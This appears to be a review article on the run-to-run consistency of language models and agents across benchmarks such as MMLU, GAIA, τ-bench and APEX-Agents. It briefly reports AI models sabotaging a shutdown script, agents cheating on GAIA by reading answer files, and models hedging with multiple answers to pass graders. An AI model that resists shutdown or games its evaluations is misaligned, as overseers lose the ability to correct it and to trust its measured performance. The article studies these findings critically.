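The arithmetic shows only that the ratio could mislead. To see what had happened, Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original answers from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3: answer entropy, flip rate, self-disagreement (how often two runs of the same question give different answers) and lapse rate (how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right). Only the lapse rate requires an answer key.

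They concentrated on the hardest fifth of MMLU, where the original study had reported its rise, and like that study they judged difficulty by reasoning length. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, as Hägele and colleagues had found. But in all three families, the other four measures were all lower in the largest model than in the smallest. The same was true on GPQA, for both the full set and its hardest fifth.

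The flip rate could have risen on hard questions, because a model that moves from always failing a question to sometimes getting it right becomes less consistent. It fell instead, which suggests that the small models often spread their answers over several options rather than repeating one mistake. The lapse rate is also a demanding test for a large model, because the questions it usually gets right include harder ones that the small model rarely gets right.

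The two papers disagree less about the facts than their wording suggests. In the formulas above, variance is the flip rate multiplied by a constant, so the shrinking variance in the original study already implied that fewer answers changed. Graham and colleagues also overstate the original claim when they describe it as coherence degrading with model size. In the original study's revised abstract, the effect of size depends on the experiment.

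The re-measurement compares the smallest and largest models in each family, and the smallest are very weak. Gemma 3, for example, starts at 1 billion parameters, far smaller than any model an organisation would choose for difficult work. A fall in inconsistency between 1 and 27 billion parameters is good evidence that very small models are erratic, but weaker evidence about a choice between two large ones. On MMLU, the flip rates also reflect the changes in sample questions. The Qwen3 results are the cleanest, because only that family had no unreadable answers.

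The objection is much weaker against the original finding on reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions with longer reasoning, which would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose. In an appendix, Hägele and colleagues also use a simpler version of the split, which counts each answer as right or wrong and whose variance is exactly the flip rate. On GPQA, this variance grew with reasoning length too. They did not compute a ratio from it for a set of questions, because a changed answer adds to the error when the modal answer is right but can reduce it when the modal answer is wrong. So the evidence that models are less consistent on questions they reason about for longer does not depend on the disputed ratio.

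### What the ratio is still good for

Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the re-measurement, but Sohl-Dickstein had answered much of the objection in February, in response to RobertM. He wrote that the measure is separate from both the overall error rate and the consistency of successful runs. He considered RobertM's hypothetical model much better than one with consistent errors, because any bad behaviour would be less likely to repeat across runs. He also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce errors in general but make no real effort to change the balance between bias and variance. On this view, a very dependable model can have a high ratio, and the ratio was never meant to measure dependability.

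The ratio does show an organisation what kind of error remains, and therefore whether repeating a task will help. In the worked example, the large model's errors all occur on questions it usually answers correctly. If an office ran each question three times and took the majority answer, the large model's accuracy would rise from 90% to about 97%. The small model's would rise from 42% to only about 47%, and it could not pass 60% even with many more runs, because repetition cannot correct an answer that is wrong every time.

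Hägele and colleagues tested this kind of repair on GPQA. They had o4-mini answer each question 320 times by giving a probability for each option, then averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Each doubling of the group size roughly halved the variance, while bias hardly changed. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents whose actions cannot be undone. A benefits office, for example, could compare several draft decisions before sending a letter, but not after an agent has already paid the claim.

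### Why a sensible model can change its answer

All the measures so far count a changed answer as a fault, but even a coherent model can change its answer when the question is ambiguous or when it is indifferent between the options. Graham and colleagues illustrate both causes with other researchers' experiments.

Their example of ambiguity comes from an experiment by Schlatter and others, in which reasoning models worked through a series of problems and were told to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script instead, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that most of this resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. Different runs had apparently resolved the same unclear instruction differently. A model told both to close every claim within a day and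 to wait for missing documents would be in a similar position, and its answers might vary until somebody decided which instruction came first.

Khan and others take their example of indifference from Mazeika and others, who asked models to choose between saving the lives of people from different countries and found that a model would pick a given country with a certain probability. A model with no preference still has to name a country, so a trivial association with the country's name may decide the answer. When Khan and others added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

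Neither explanation fits MMLU or GPQA perfectly, because their questions are supposed to have one correct answer. But a model that cannot tell two options apart is much like one with no preference between them, and a multiple-choice test gives it no way to indicate this. An institution can avoid this problem by letting the model refer cases to a person. A model that refers the same case every time is consistent, even though it has not decided the case.

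In research on indifference, Mazeika and others found that the choices of more capable models fit a single, stable set of preferences more closely. Ajayi and others later tested these preferences by editing the options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, but models at every level of capability often failed this test. Larger models may therefore be more consistent on a fixed list of choices without having preferences that hold when the list changes slightly.

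### Short questions with little excuse for contradiction

To exclude ambiguity and indifference, Graham and colleagues put together 175 short, clear questions in which either the stakes are high or one answer is plainly better. In one, someone asks whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back to its owner. In another, someone who has drunk four beers in two hours asks for confirmation that it is fine to drive home. Others concern AI safety, the model's knowledge of itself and its situation, and users with false beliefs.

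The researchers asked each of 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, every question 20 times. The models answered in their own words, so they could say that a question was unclear, and saying so every time counted as a single position. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each set of 20 answers together and put answers in different groups only if they contradicted each other, for instance by recommending incompatible actions. The researchers calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all 20 answers are compatible.

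The average entropy was 0.06 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If one answer in 20 contradicts the rest, the entropy for that question is about 0.2, so a model that gave one such answer on three questions in ten, and none on the others, would average 0.06. On average, then, the models rarely contradicted themselves. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Even the most consistent model gave at least one contradictory answer on 6% of the questions, which were chosen to leave little room for disagreement. A person asking for advice once would seldom notice these contradictions, but an organisation with thousands of similar requests probably would.

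The test can detect serious inconsistency. The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on narrow and often harmful material. The version trained to write insecure computer code scored 0.89. These models have the same size and starting point as the ordinary GPT-4.1, so training alone can change consistency a great deal. Part of the inconsistency may reflect lost ability, because the insecure-code version also fell from 94% to 78% on school mathematics problems. But other versions became inconsistent without losing any mathematical ability. For models trained on politically slanted answers to economics questions, adding an equal amount of ordinary material restored consistency to normal. Graham and colleagues tried this only a few times, but the result matters to any organisation planning to train a model on its own specialised files.

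The low scores of the ordinary models do not show that these models are consistent in general. Graham and colleagues chose the questions and had no independent test of whether each was unambiguous. They acknowledge that the questions resemble those developers already train commercial models to answer well, which could favour those models. None of the questions involves a long file or a body of rules. Most of the models answered with reasoning switched off, and three used a low setting, so the test also left out the long reasoning that went with inconsistent answers in the earlier study.

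The results also depend heavily on one AI judge, Opus 4.8. When it sorted the same answers again in a different order, it reached the same verdict on whether a set contained any contradiction 92% of the time. It made no mistakes on 87 sets of artificial answers for which the researchers knew the correct grouping. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, largely agreed with it, but both judges come from Anthropic, as do six of the 16 models. A panel of human readers would have been a useful check.

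The 16 models include small, medium and large versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, but Graham and colleagues draw no conclusion about size from this test. With average scores so close to zero, the questions were probably too easy to reveal much of a trend.

### Small and medium-sized models

In a separate study, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes on new runs, asking each model every question ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, and MedQA, which is drawn from American medical licensing exams. The paper is a shorter version of *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, so the two do not count as independent evidence.

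The IBM researchers call a model consistent on a question if it gives the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs. They treat this as equivalent to a success rate of 99%, which is too generous because a model with only a 90% chance of giving its usual answer would pass about 74% of the time. In the earlier example, the large model would count as consistent on all ten questions and the small model on only four, even though only the small model ever gives ten identical answers.

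On MMLU-Redux, the medium-sized models were far more consistent:

| Model | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | Consistent at temperature 1.0 | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 11% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 50% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 34% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 80.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 87% | 82.6% |

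Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that limited consistency is mostly a problem of small models. The gap is large enough to take seriously, and it widens at the higher temperature, but the evidence comes from only three medium-sized models. These differ from the small ones in training and release date as well as size. The Mixtral result is also odd, because its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 9 to 10 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with such consistent answers unless one whole run went badly wrong.

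The researchers warn that larger models are trained on more text, which is more likely to include the benchmark questions. A model that has memorised an answer will repeat it reliably, but memorisation would not help with a claimant's file that was not in the training data.

IBM's Granite models permit a fairer comparison, because the study includes versions of Granite 3.1 with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Among the base versions, which have had no training in following instructions, consistency on MMLU-Redux at temperature 0.3 rose from 24% in the smaller model to 63% in the larger. On MedQA it fell from 49% to 40%. The instruction-trained versions tied on MedQA at 75%. (Their MMLU-Redux results are unusable, because the published row for the 2-billion model is identical in every column to the row for a different 8-billion model, which looks like a copying error.)

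MedQA was much harder for these models, so the contrast fits the idea that size helps less with consistency on difficult questions. But this evidence comes from only two small models in one family. Although the models tied at 75% consistency on MedQA, more of the larger model's consistent answers were correct. It was consistently right on 32% of the questions and consistently wrong on 44%, while the smaller model was consistently right on 22% and consistently wrong on 53%.

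A small model can also be very consistent after suitable training. On MedQA at temperature 0.3, a medical version of Llama 3 8B was consistent on 96% of the questions, compared with 72% for the model it was built from. But BioMistral 7B, another medically trained model, was slightly less consistent than the model it was built from (75% compared with 79%), and only about a third of its consistent answers were right.

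The study also gives some indication of when agreement between runs signals a correct answer. On MMLU-Redux at temperature 1.0, Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on half the questions, and 86% of those answers were right, compared with an overall accuracy of about 62%. On MedQA at the same temperature, Mistral 7B Instruct was consistent on 43% of the questions, but only 19% of those answers were right, below its overall accuracy of 30%. An office that reran its cases and trusted the answers that agreed would have done well with the first model and badly with the second.

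## Customer-service and research agents across two years of models

Much office work takes a series of actions, and two runs of the same case can diverge at any of them. The broadest study of consistency in such work is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They report that agents became much more accurate over two years but only slightly more reliable, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The finding about size is harder to interpret, because a model that always fails gets a perfect score for consistency.

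### Fifteen models and 191 tasks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo are the oldest, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are among the newest. The companies do not publish parameter counts for these models, so "smaller" in this study means a model that its maker sells as fast and cheap, such as Google's Flash models. Most of the comparisons are between newer and older models.

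The customer-service tasks come from the airline part of τ-bench. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes bookings, and succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found faults in the rest. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, for example, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, and some tasks were impossible because they referred to dates in the past. Dropping the faulty tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably raise consistency. One likely reason is that an agent that always follows the policy will fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, which counts as consistent.

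The 165 research tasks come from GAIA, a set of questions that people usually find easy but that take several steps to answer. The agent may have to search the web, read a spreadsheet or run some code, and its short final answer has to match the answer key. Questions at the easiest of GAIA's three levels take one or two steps, and those at the hardest take six or more.

The paper describes running each task five times, at temperature zero where the user can set it. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so the researchers used the models' default settings. This may put the newer models at a disadvantage, because more of them are reasoning models, whose runs probably included more deliberate randomness. Conditions could also differ between runs, because the simulated customer in τ-bench is a language model that can phrase things differently each time, and the web pages that GAIA agents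 visit can change.

### The outcome consistency score

For each task, the researchers take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². The average over all T tasks is the agent's outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

| Share of runs that succeed (p) | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 |

The score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it equals 1 minus four times the variance of a pass-or-fail result. It falls quickly once results are mixed. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two. Its score would be 0.04.

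With few runs, the score also somewhat overstates consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes all five have the same result. Over many tasks, such an agent would average 0.2 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three.

The first and last rows of the table have the same score, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure predictability separately from success. An office can plan around an agent that always fails at a certain kind of case. But a very weak agent can also score well. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in only 20.5% of its runs and still had an outcome consistency of 0.761, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

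### A mistake in the preprint

The first public version of the paper miscalculated this score, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains. The researchers had estimated the variance on each task with a formula meant for inferring a population's variance from a sample, which with five runs gives 5/4 of the observed variance. They divided this by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the result from 1. Any task with mixed results therefore got 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the software replaced with 0.

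An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore got the same score for the task as one that succeeded in two. In effect, the preprint reported the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result. Four readers noticed the problem independently, and the final paper uses the corrected formula.

The mistake made agents look less consistent than they were. An older τ-bench table on the dashboard still has the uncorrected scores, and in it an agent with 78.5% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.50. The corrected formula would give the same runs a score between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on how the mixed tasks split between successes and failures. The least accurate of the table's 13 agents, which succeeded in 32.1% of runs, has the second-highest consistency score.

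The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The file containing each question also held the correct answer, in a folder the agent could open, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The final version blocks these routes and fixes a fault that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. Both problems could distort measured consistency as well as accuracy. An agent that finds the answers on only some runs appears inconsistent, and an agent that can't open spreadsheets appears consistent because it fails those tasks every time.

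The main conclusion stayed the same through all these changes. *New Paper*, the AI as Normal Technology newsletter post announcing the preprint, described "only modest reliability gains" across 14 models, and the final paper calls the gains small.

### Small gains over 24 months

That conclusion is about an overall reliability score, which is the average of scores for consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and "predictability" (a comparison of the agent's stated confidence with its results). The consistency score combines outcome consistency with the similarity of the agent's actions and the steadiness of its costs. Outcome consistency makes up one ninth of the overall score, so even a large error in it changes the total very little. For the same reason, the slow rise in overall reliability is weak evidence about whether agents reach the same result twice.

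Averaged over the two benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku has an overall reliability of 0.69, the lowest of the 15 agents, and the best agent has 0.87. Their accuracies are 16.7% and 74.6%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability lags behind accuracy. The lag looks smaller relative to how much each measure could improve, because reliability started high. Starting from Claude 3 Haiku's scores, the best agent closed more than half of the distance to perfect reliability and about 70% of the distance to perfect accuracy.

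Progress was moderate on τ-bench and slight on GAIA. The researchers suggest that steady behaviour is easier in an airline's booking system, with its fixed set of tools, than on the open web, though they say differences in difficulty or testing could also explain the gap.

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of questions correctly, nearly twice the 33.2% of GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, but its outcome consistency was only 0.60, compared with 0.58. The two accuracies are a similar distance from 50%, so the formula gives neither model an advantage. This is one of the study's clearest cases of a large gain in ability with almost no gain in consistency. GPT-5.5's overall reliability score was higher than that of this version of GPT-5.2, at 0.79 compared with 0.72, although Princeton describes it as no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. More than half of the increase came from better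 recovery when the researchers deliberately made its tools fail.

Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.795, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.829. These figures appear to come from three runs per task, not the five described in the paper. Every published accuracy corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 78 runs (26 tasks, three runs each), and most of them would be impossible with 130 runs (five per task). With three runs, every task with mixed results scores exactly 1/9, so one can calculate from the average how many tasks had the same result on every run.

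| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with the same result every time | Tasks it always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 19 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 20 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 21 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

The three models span two years, but the first and last differ in consistency by only two tasks, which could easily be chance with so few tasks. The last column changed far more. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mostly because it failed the same 16 or more tasks on every run, whereas GPT-5.5 was consistent mostly because it kept succeeding. The outcome consistency score hardly reflects this difference, even though a customer with a routine request would have been much safer with GPT-5.5.

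The study also tested whether agents could cope with reworded requests. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real customers produce. The score is the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and newer models generally did a little better. The measure compares only average accuracy, so an agent would still get a perfect score if rewording made it fail five tasks it had solved and solve five it had failed.

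### Smaller models and repeated failure

Rabanser and colleagues write that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, while consistency often declines. The corrected scores support this less clearly than the text suggests. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, four agents share the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. Three of them answered between 68% and 80% of the questions correctly, while the fourth, Claude 3 Haiku, answered 12.9% correctly.

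Some of Haiku's score follows from its low accuracy alone. For any given accuracy, outcome consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, as model B did in the earlier example. If that chance is 12.9%, the score is (2 × 0.129 − 1)², or 0.55, so an agent with this accuracy cannot score any lower. At an accuracy near 50%, the minimum is close to 0.

To allow roughly for this, the last column below shows how far each agent got from its own minimum towards a perfect score of 1, as a fraction of that distance.

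| Model | GAIA accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

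After the adjustment, Claude 3 Haiku drops from joint first to eleventh of the 15 agents. The four most accurate agents score between 0.76 and 0.81, and the eight that answered fewer than half of the questions correctly score between 0.53 and 0.76. By this measure, the most capable agents are somewhat more consistent, and much of the weakest model's apparent consistency came from repeated failure.

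Repeated failure does not explain everything, however. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash within a month of each other, which makes them the best available pair for judging the effect of size. Both are about 50% accurate on GAIA, so the formula favors neither, and their outcome consistency there is the same. Averaged over both benchmarks, Flash is slightly ahead, 0.73 to 0.69, but the gap on τ-bench amounts to about two tasks. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google also gives the broader consistency score, which includes actions and costs. On that score, Pro leads on GAIA (0.72 to 0.70) and Flash leads on τ-bench (0.75 to 0.74).

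For these two models, the larger one was more accurate and about equally consistent. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, consistency usually rose with size, but those comparisons began with models far weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nothing in the Google results indicates that size does harm. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for model size, training data and the software around the model, since their own study varies at least size and training data at once.

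### Similar actions in a different order

The researchers also recorded the actions agents took before reaching a result. They counted how often each type of action, such as a search or a database query, occurred in a run, and measured how much the mix differed between runs of the same task. They compared the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

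Agents were more consistent in the mix of actions they took than in the order. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.88 for mix and 0.82 for order on τ-bench, and 0.71 and 0.53 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a sign of unstable planning. But part of the gap comes from the measures themselves, because changing the mix of actions always changes the sequence too, but not the reverse. The two scores also use different units. Even an agent that only reordered steps harmlessly would show a gap.

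Whether the order of an agent's steps matters depends on the rules. An agent may look up a fare and a passenger's baggage allowance in either order, but it should check a caller's identity before it opens the account. Auditing is also harder when the order varies, because an auditor cannot compare each file with one standard procedure.

Resource use varied as well. The score for it is based on how much time, money and other resources vary around their average. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 on GAIA means a typical spread of about half the average, and its 0.84 on τ-bench means about a sixth. An office that pays by usage would find the research tasks much harder to budget for than the customer-service tasks.

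Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are less consistent because they have more ways of solving a problem, so different runs take different routes. This is reasonable, but they did not test it. Testing it would require checking whether larger models take more varied routes, and whether results change more often on the tasks where the routes vary most.

The paper's own figures give this explanation little support. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both its mix of actions (0.87 versus 0.82) and their order (0.71 versus 0.64), the reverse of what the explanation predicts. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, varied the order of its actions almost as much as GPT-5.5 did, with scores of 0.55 and 0.53. Yet Haiku's outcomes were far more consistent, mainly because nearly all its attempts failed. A model can also vary the order of its actions and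 still reach consistent outcomes, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did when it scored only 0.61 for order but 0.84 for outcome consistency.

### Easy and hard research questions

GAIA's three difficulty levels allow a more direct look at hard tasks. Every model's accuracy fell with each harder level. Outcome consistency typically moved in one direction as tasks got harder, falling steadily for some agents and rising steadily for others. Rabanser and colleagues had thought it might be lowest on the medium tasks, because agents would mostly succeed on the easy ones and mostly fail on the hard ones.

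Both patterns fit the p(1 − p) argument, in which results vary most when the success rate is 50%. If a strong agent's success rate drops from about 90% on easy tasks to 55% on hard ones, it moves closer to 50% and its consistency falls. A weak agent whose rate drops from 40% to 5% becomes more consistent because it moves away from 50%. The researchers give the same explanation for the agents that became more consistent, which failed regularly because their accuracy on hard tasks was low. A U-shape would appear only if an agent's success rate passed through 50% around the middle level.

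Costs became less predictable on harder tasks for most models. The Gemini models and many of the Claude models also took many more actions on these tasks, which the researchers call a "try harder" strategy. Robustness to tool failures and changed data formats had no clear relation to task difficulty.

### Whether a capable enough model would be consistent anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study unless accuracy is perfect. A model that is always right is also always consistent, but current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in consistency, because one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails on different tasks each time.

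In the range where most of the 15 agents on the dashboard fall, accuracy predicts consistency poorly. GPT-5.2 answered 33.2% of the GAIA questions correctly with an outcome consistency of 0.58, while another agent answered 30.8% correctly with a consistency of 0.73. GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but clearly less consistent.

But the objection begins to apply well before accuracy is perfect. An agent's outcome consistency must be at least 0.64 at 90% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so two agents with 99% accuracy could hardly differ by this measure. For the most accurate agents in the study, with about 84.6% on τ-bench and 79.2% on GAIA, the minimum is only 0.48 and 0.34, so their accuracy doesn't determine whether they are steady or erratic. On routine work where models reach 99% accuracy, scaling that improves accuracy would also improve consistency.

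The high score would not be enough for every office. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every case makes about 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and nobody can tell beforehand which cases it will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful for assistance, where someone reviews its work, but unacceptable for automation, where its output is final.

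### Two benchmarks and one set-up for each

The evidence covers only two benchmarks, as the researchers acknowledge. The 26 τ-bench tasks all come from one fictional airline, and tasks with ambiguous descriptions were excluded. Excluding them makes the test fair, but ambiguous requests are common in real customer service and are a likely source of inconsistent decisions. Each GAIA question has one short factual answer, which makes it easier to mark than most research an office would commission.

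The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Another scaffold could change the results considerably. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.33% with the general-purpose scaffold that the reliability study used for GAIA and 42.22% with one built for the benchmark, according to Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. The same model scored 77.78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Princeton's *Claude Code* page. These scores measure accuracy on a different test, so they do not show how consistency would change. But the scaffold alone made a difference of 44 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with Claude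 Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Running the agents at temperature zero may also make some of them look more consistent than they would be in use. The researchers point out that an office might need a higher temperature for the best accuracy, and would then get more variation between runs.

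## Banking, consulting and corporate law tasks

A banker or lawyer may spend hours on one request, working from dozens of files, and a single wrong figure can spoil the result. In three benchmarks from 2026, agents repeated work of this kind or, in one case, ran a whole business. All three compare models from different makers and generations, so they do not isolate the effect of size.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) tested eight agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The benchmark comes from Mercor, which sells evaluations and training data to AI developers. Each team of professionals took on roles such as partner or associate and spent five to ten days on a made-up client project. Each project produced a "world" of 166 files on average, including emails, spreadsheets and slides. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks across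 33 worlds, 160 for each profession.

They estimated that the average task would take an expert 1.8 hours, which is probably a little high. When other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, they took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours for the same tasks.

### How a run passes or fails

In one short task, the agent must calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of the consumer health company Kenvue (ticker KVUE) to two decimal places. It must take the share price from a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that estimates a company's value from its expected future cash. It then divides the price by the diluted earnings per share (which allow for shares the company may still have to issue) in the annual financials dated 23 December 2025.

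In an invented example, the spreadsheet gives a price of $24.00 and diluted earnings are $0.80 a share, so the right answer is 30.00. An agent that found both files but used basic earnings of $0.81 would answer 29.63 and fail.

Each task has a rubric of one to ten criteria, each a statement that is true or false of the agent's output. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each criterion separately. It receives the request, the final output and any changed files, but not the steps the agent took. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, so a legal memo that meets four out of five fails.

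Small lapses compound under this rule. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of four independent criteria would pass 66% of its runs, but would pass eight in a row only about 3% of the time.

### Eight runs of every task

Each agent attempted every task eight times. When Vidgen and colleagues set a temperature, they chose one between 0.7 and 1.0, so some of the variation between attempts was deliberate. The last two columns below follow from their results.

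| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | pass^8 ÷ pass@1 | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 0.56 | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 0.48 | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 0.48 | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 0.35 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 0.42 | 23.3% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 0.31 | 28.2% |
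| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 0.26 | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 0.08 | 14.1% |

The ratio of pass^8 to pass@1 is the share of an agent's successful runs that came from tasks it solved every time. This was 56% for Gemini 3 Flash and only 8% for Kimi K2 Thinking. More accurate models generally had higher ratios. Some correlation is expected, since pass^8 rises with the chance of success on each run. But Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally accurate, and their ratios ranged from 48% down to 35%. That difference is about 11 tasks, so it may be partly due to chance.

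The two weakest models look the most consistent in the last column. GPT-OSS-120B had mixed results on only a tenth of the tasks, mainly because it failed 88.5% of them on all eight runs. Claude 3 Haiku's high consistency score on the airline tasks had the same cause. The ratio is more useful than the last column to a firm deciding whether to trust an agent with a type of task it has done well once.

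Vidgen and colleagues' results fit poorly with their view that the agents show limited differences in consistency. They base this view on the ranking staying the same as the number of runs increases, but GPT-5 is slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro on one run and ahead of it on eight. They also report that the commercial agents all lost about 10 to 12 percentage points between pass@1 and pass^8, but this drop was more than two thirds of Grok 4's pass@1 score and less than half of Gemini 3 Flash's.

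Some of the variation may come from the judge's mistakes. In a check against human graders, the judge wrongly rejected 4 of the 212 criteria that outputs had met. If it made such mistakes at random, an agent that did a four-criterion task perfectly every time would have only a 54% chance of passing all eight runs. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the judge made no mistakes when it graded the experts' own answers to all 480 tasks, where random errors at that rate would have produced about 37. Its errors therefore probably fall mostly on borderline outputs.

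The test's closest comparison of model sizes is between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Flash was more accurate and repeated more of its successes. However, it used about eight times as many tokens per run as Pro and took more than twice as many steps, so the extra work may have helped.

The way the professionals wrote the tasks may also have favoured Flash. They could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then make the tasks harder. This would tend to remove tasks that the chosen model solved easily, which it would have solved eight times out of eight. All three models scored about 18%, behind the two leaders, which the writers had not used to test drafts.

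Vidgen and colleagues also found that when the same agent had both successful and failed runs on a task, the successful runs were about six steps shorter on average. This fits the earlier suggestion, from Hägele and colleagues' results on reasoning length, that an unusually long run is a sign of trouble.

### Hedged answers and a revised test

The best pass@1 on the original benchmark later rose to 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*. But in early July, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with one right answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026). For example, a banker valuing a company would normally choose between the mean and the median of a set of figures, but a model could present both and pass the original criteria,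 which checked only that the right number was there.

Hedging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. A model that gives both the mean and the median will pass every time, but if it had to give only one, it might pass on some runs and fail on others.

Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* describes a revised version, released in September, with 240 tasks in 31 worlds, 80 for each profession. Experts audited the tasks three times to ensure each had a single right answer. The details that determine the answer are often in an email or an old spreadsheet, much as a real firm's conventions would be, and agents are told that they may find them there. A new judge gives no credit for hedged answers, but it wrongly rejects 8.0% of correct items, compared with 5.3% for a judge without the special instructions. Grading errors may therefore account for some of the variation between runs.

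Among the top models in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent. It solved 135 of the 240 tasks (56.3%) on all four of its runs. The highest pass@1 was Claude Fable 5.1's 68.6%, so Astra's pass@1 was at most 68.6% and its ratio of pass^4 to pass@1 was at least 0.82. Astra also solved fewer tasks at least once than models of similar accuracy. Its results were closer to those of the earlier model A, which always solves some tasks and always fails the others.

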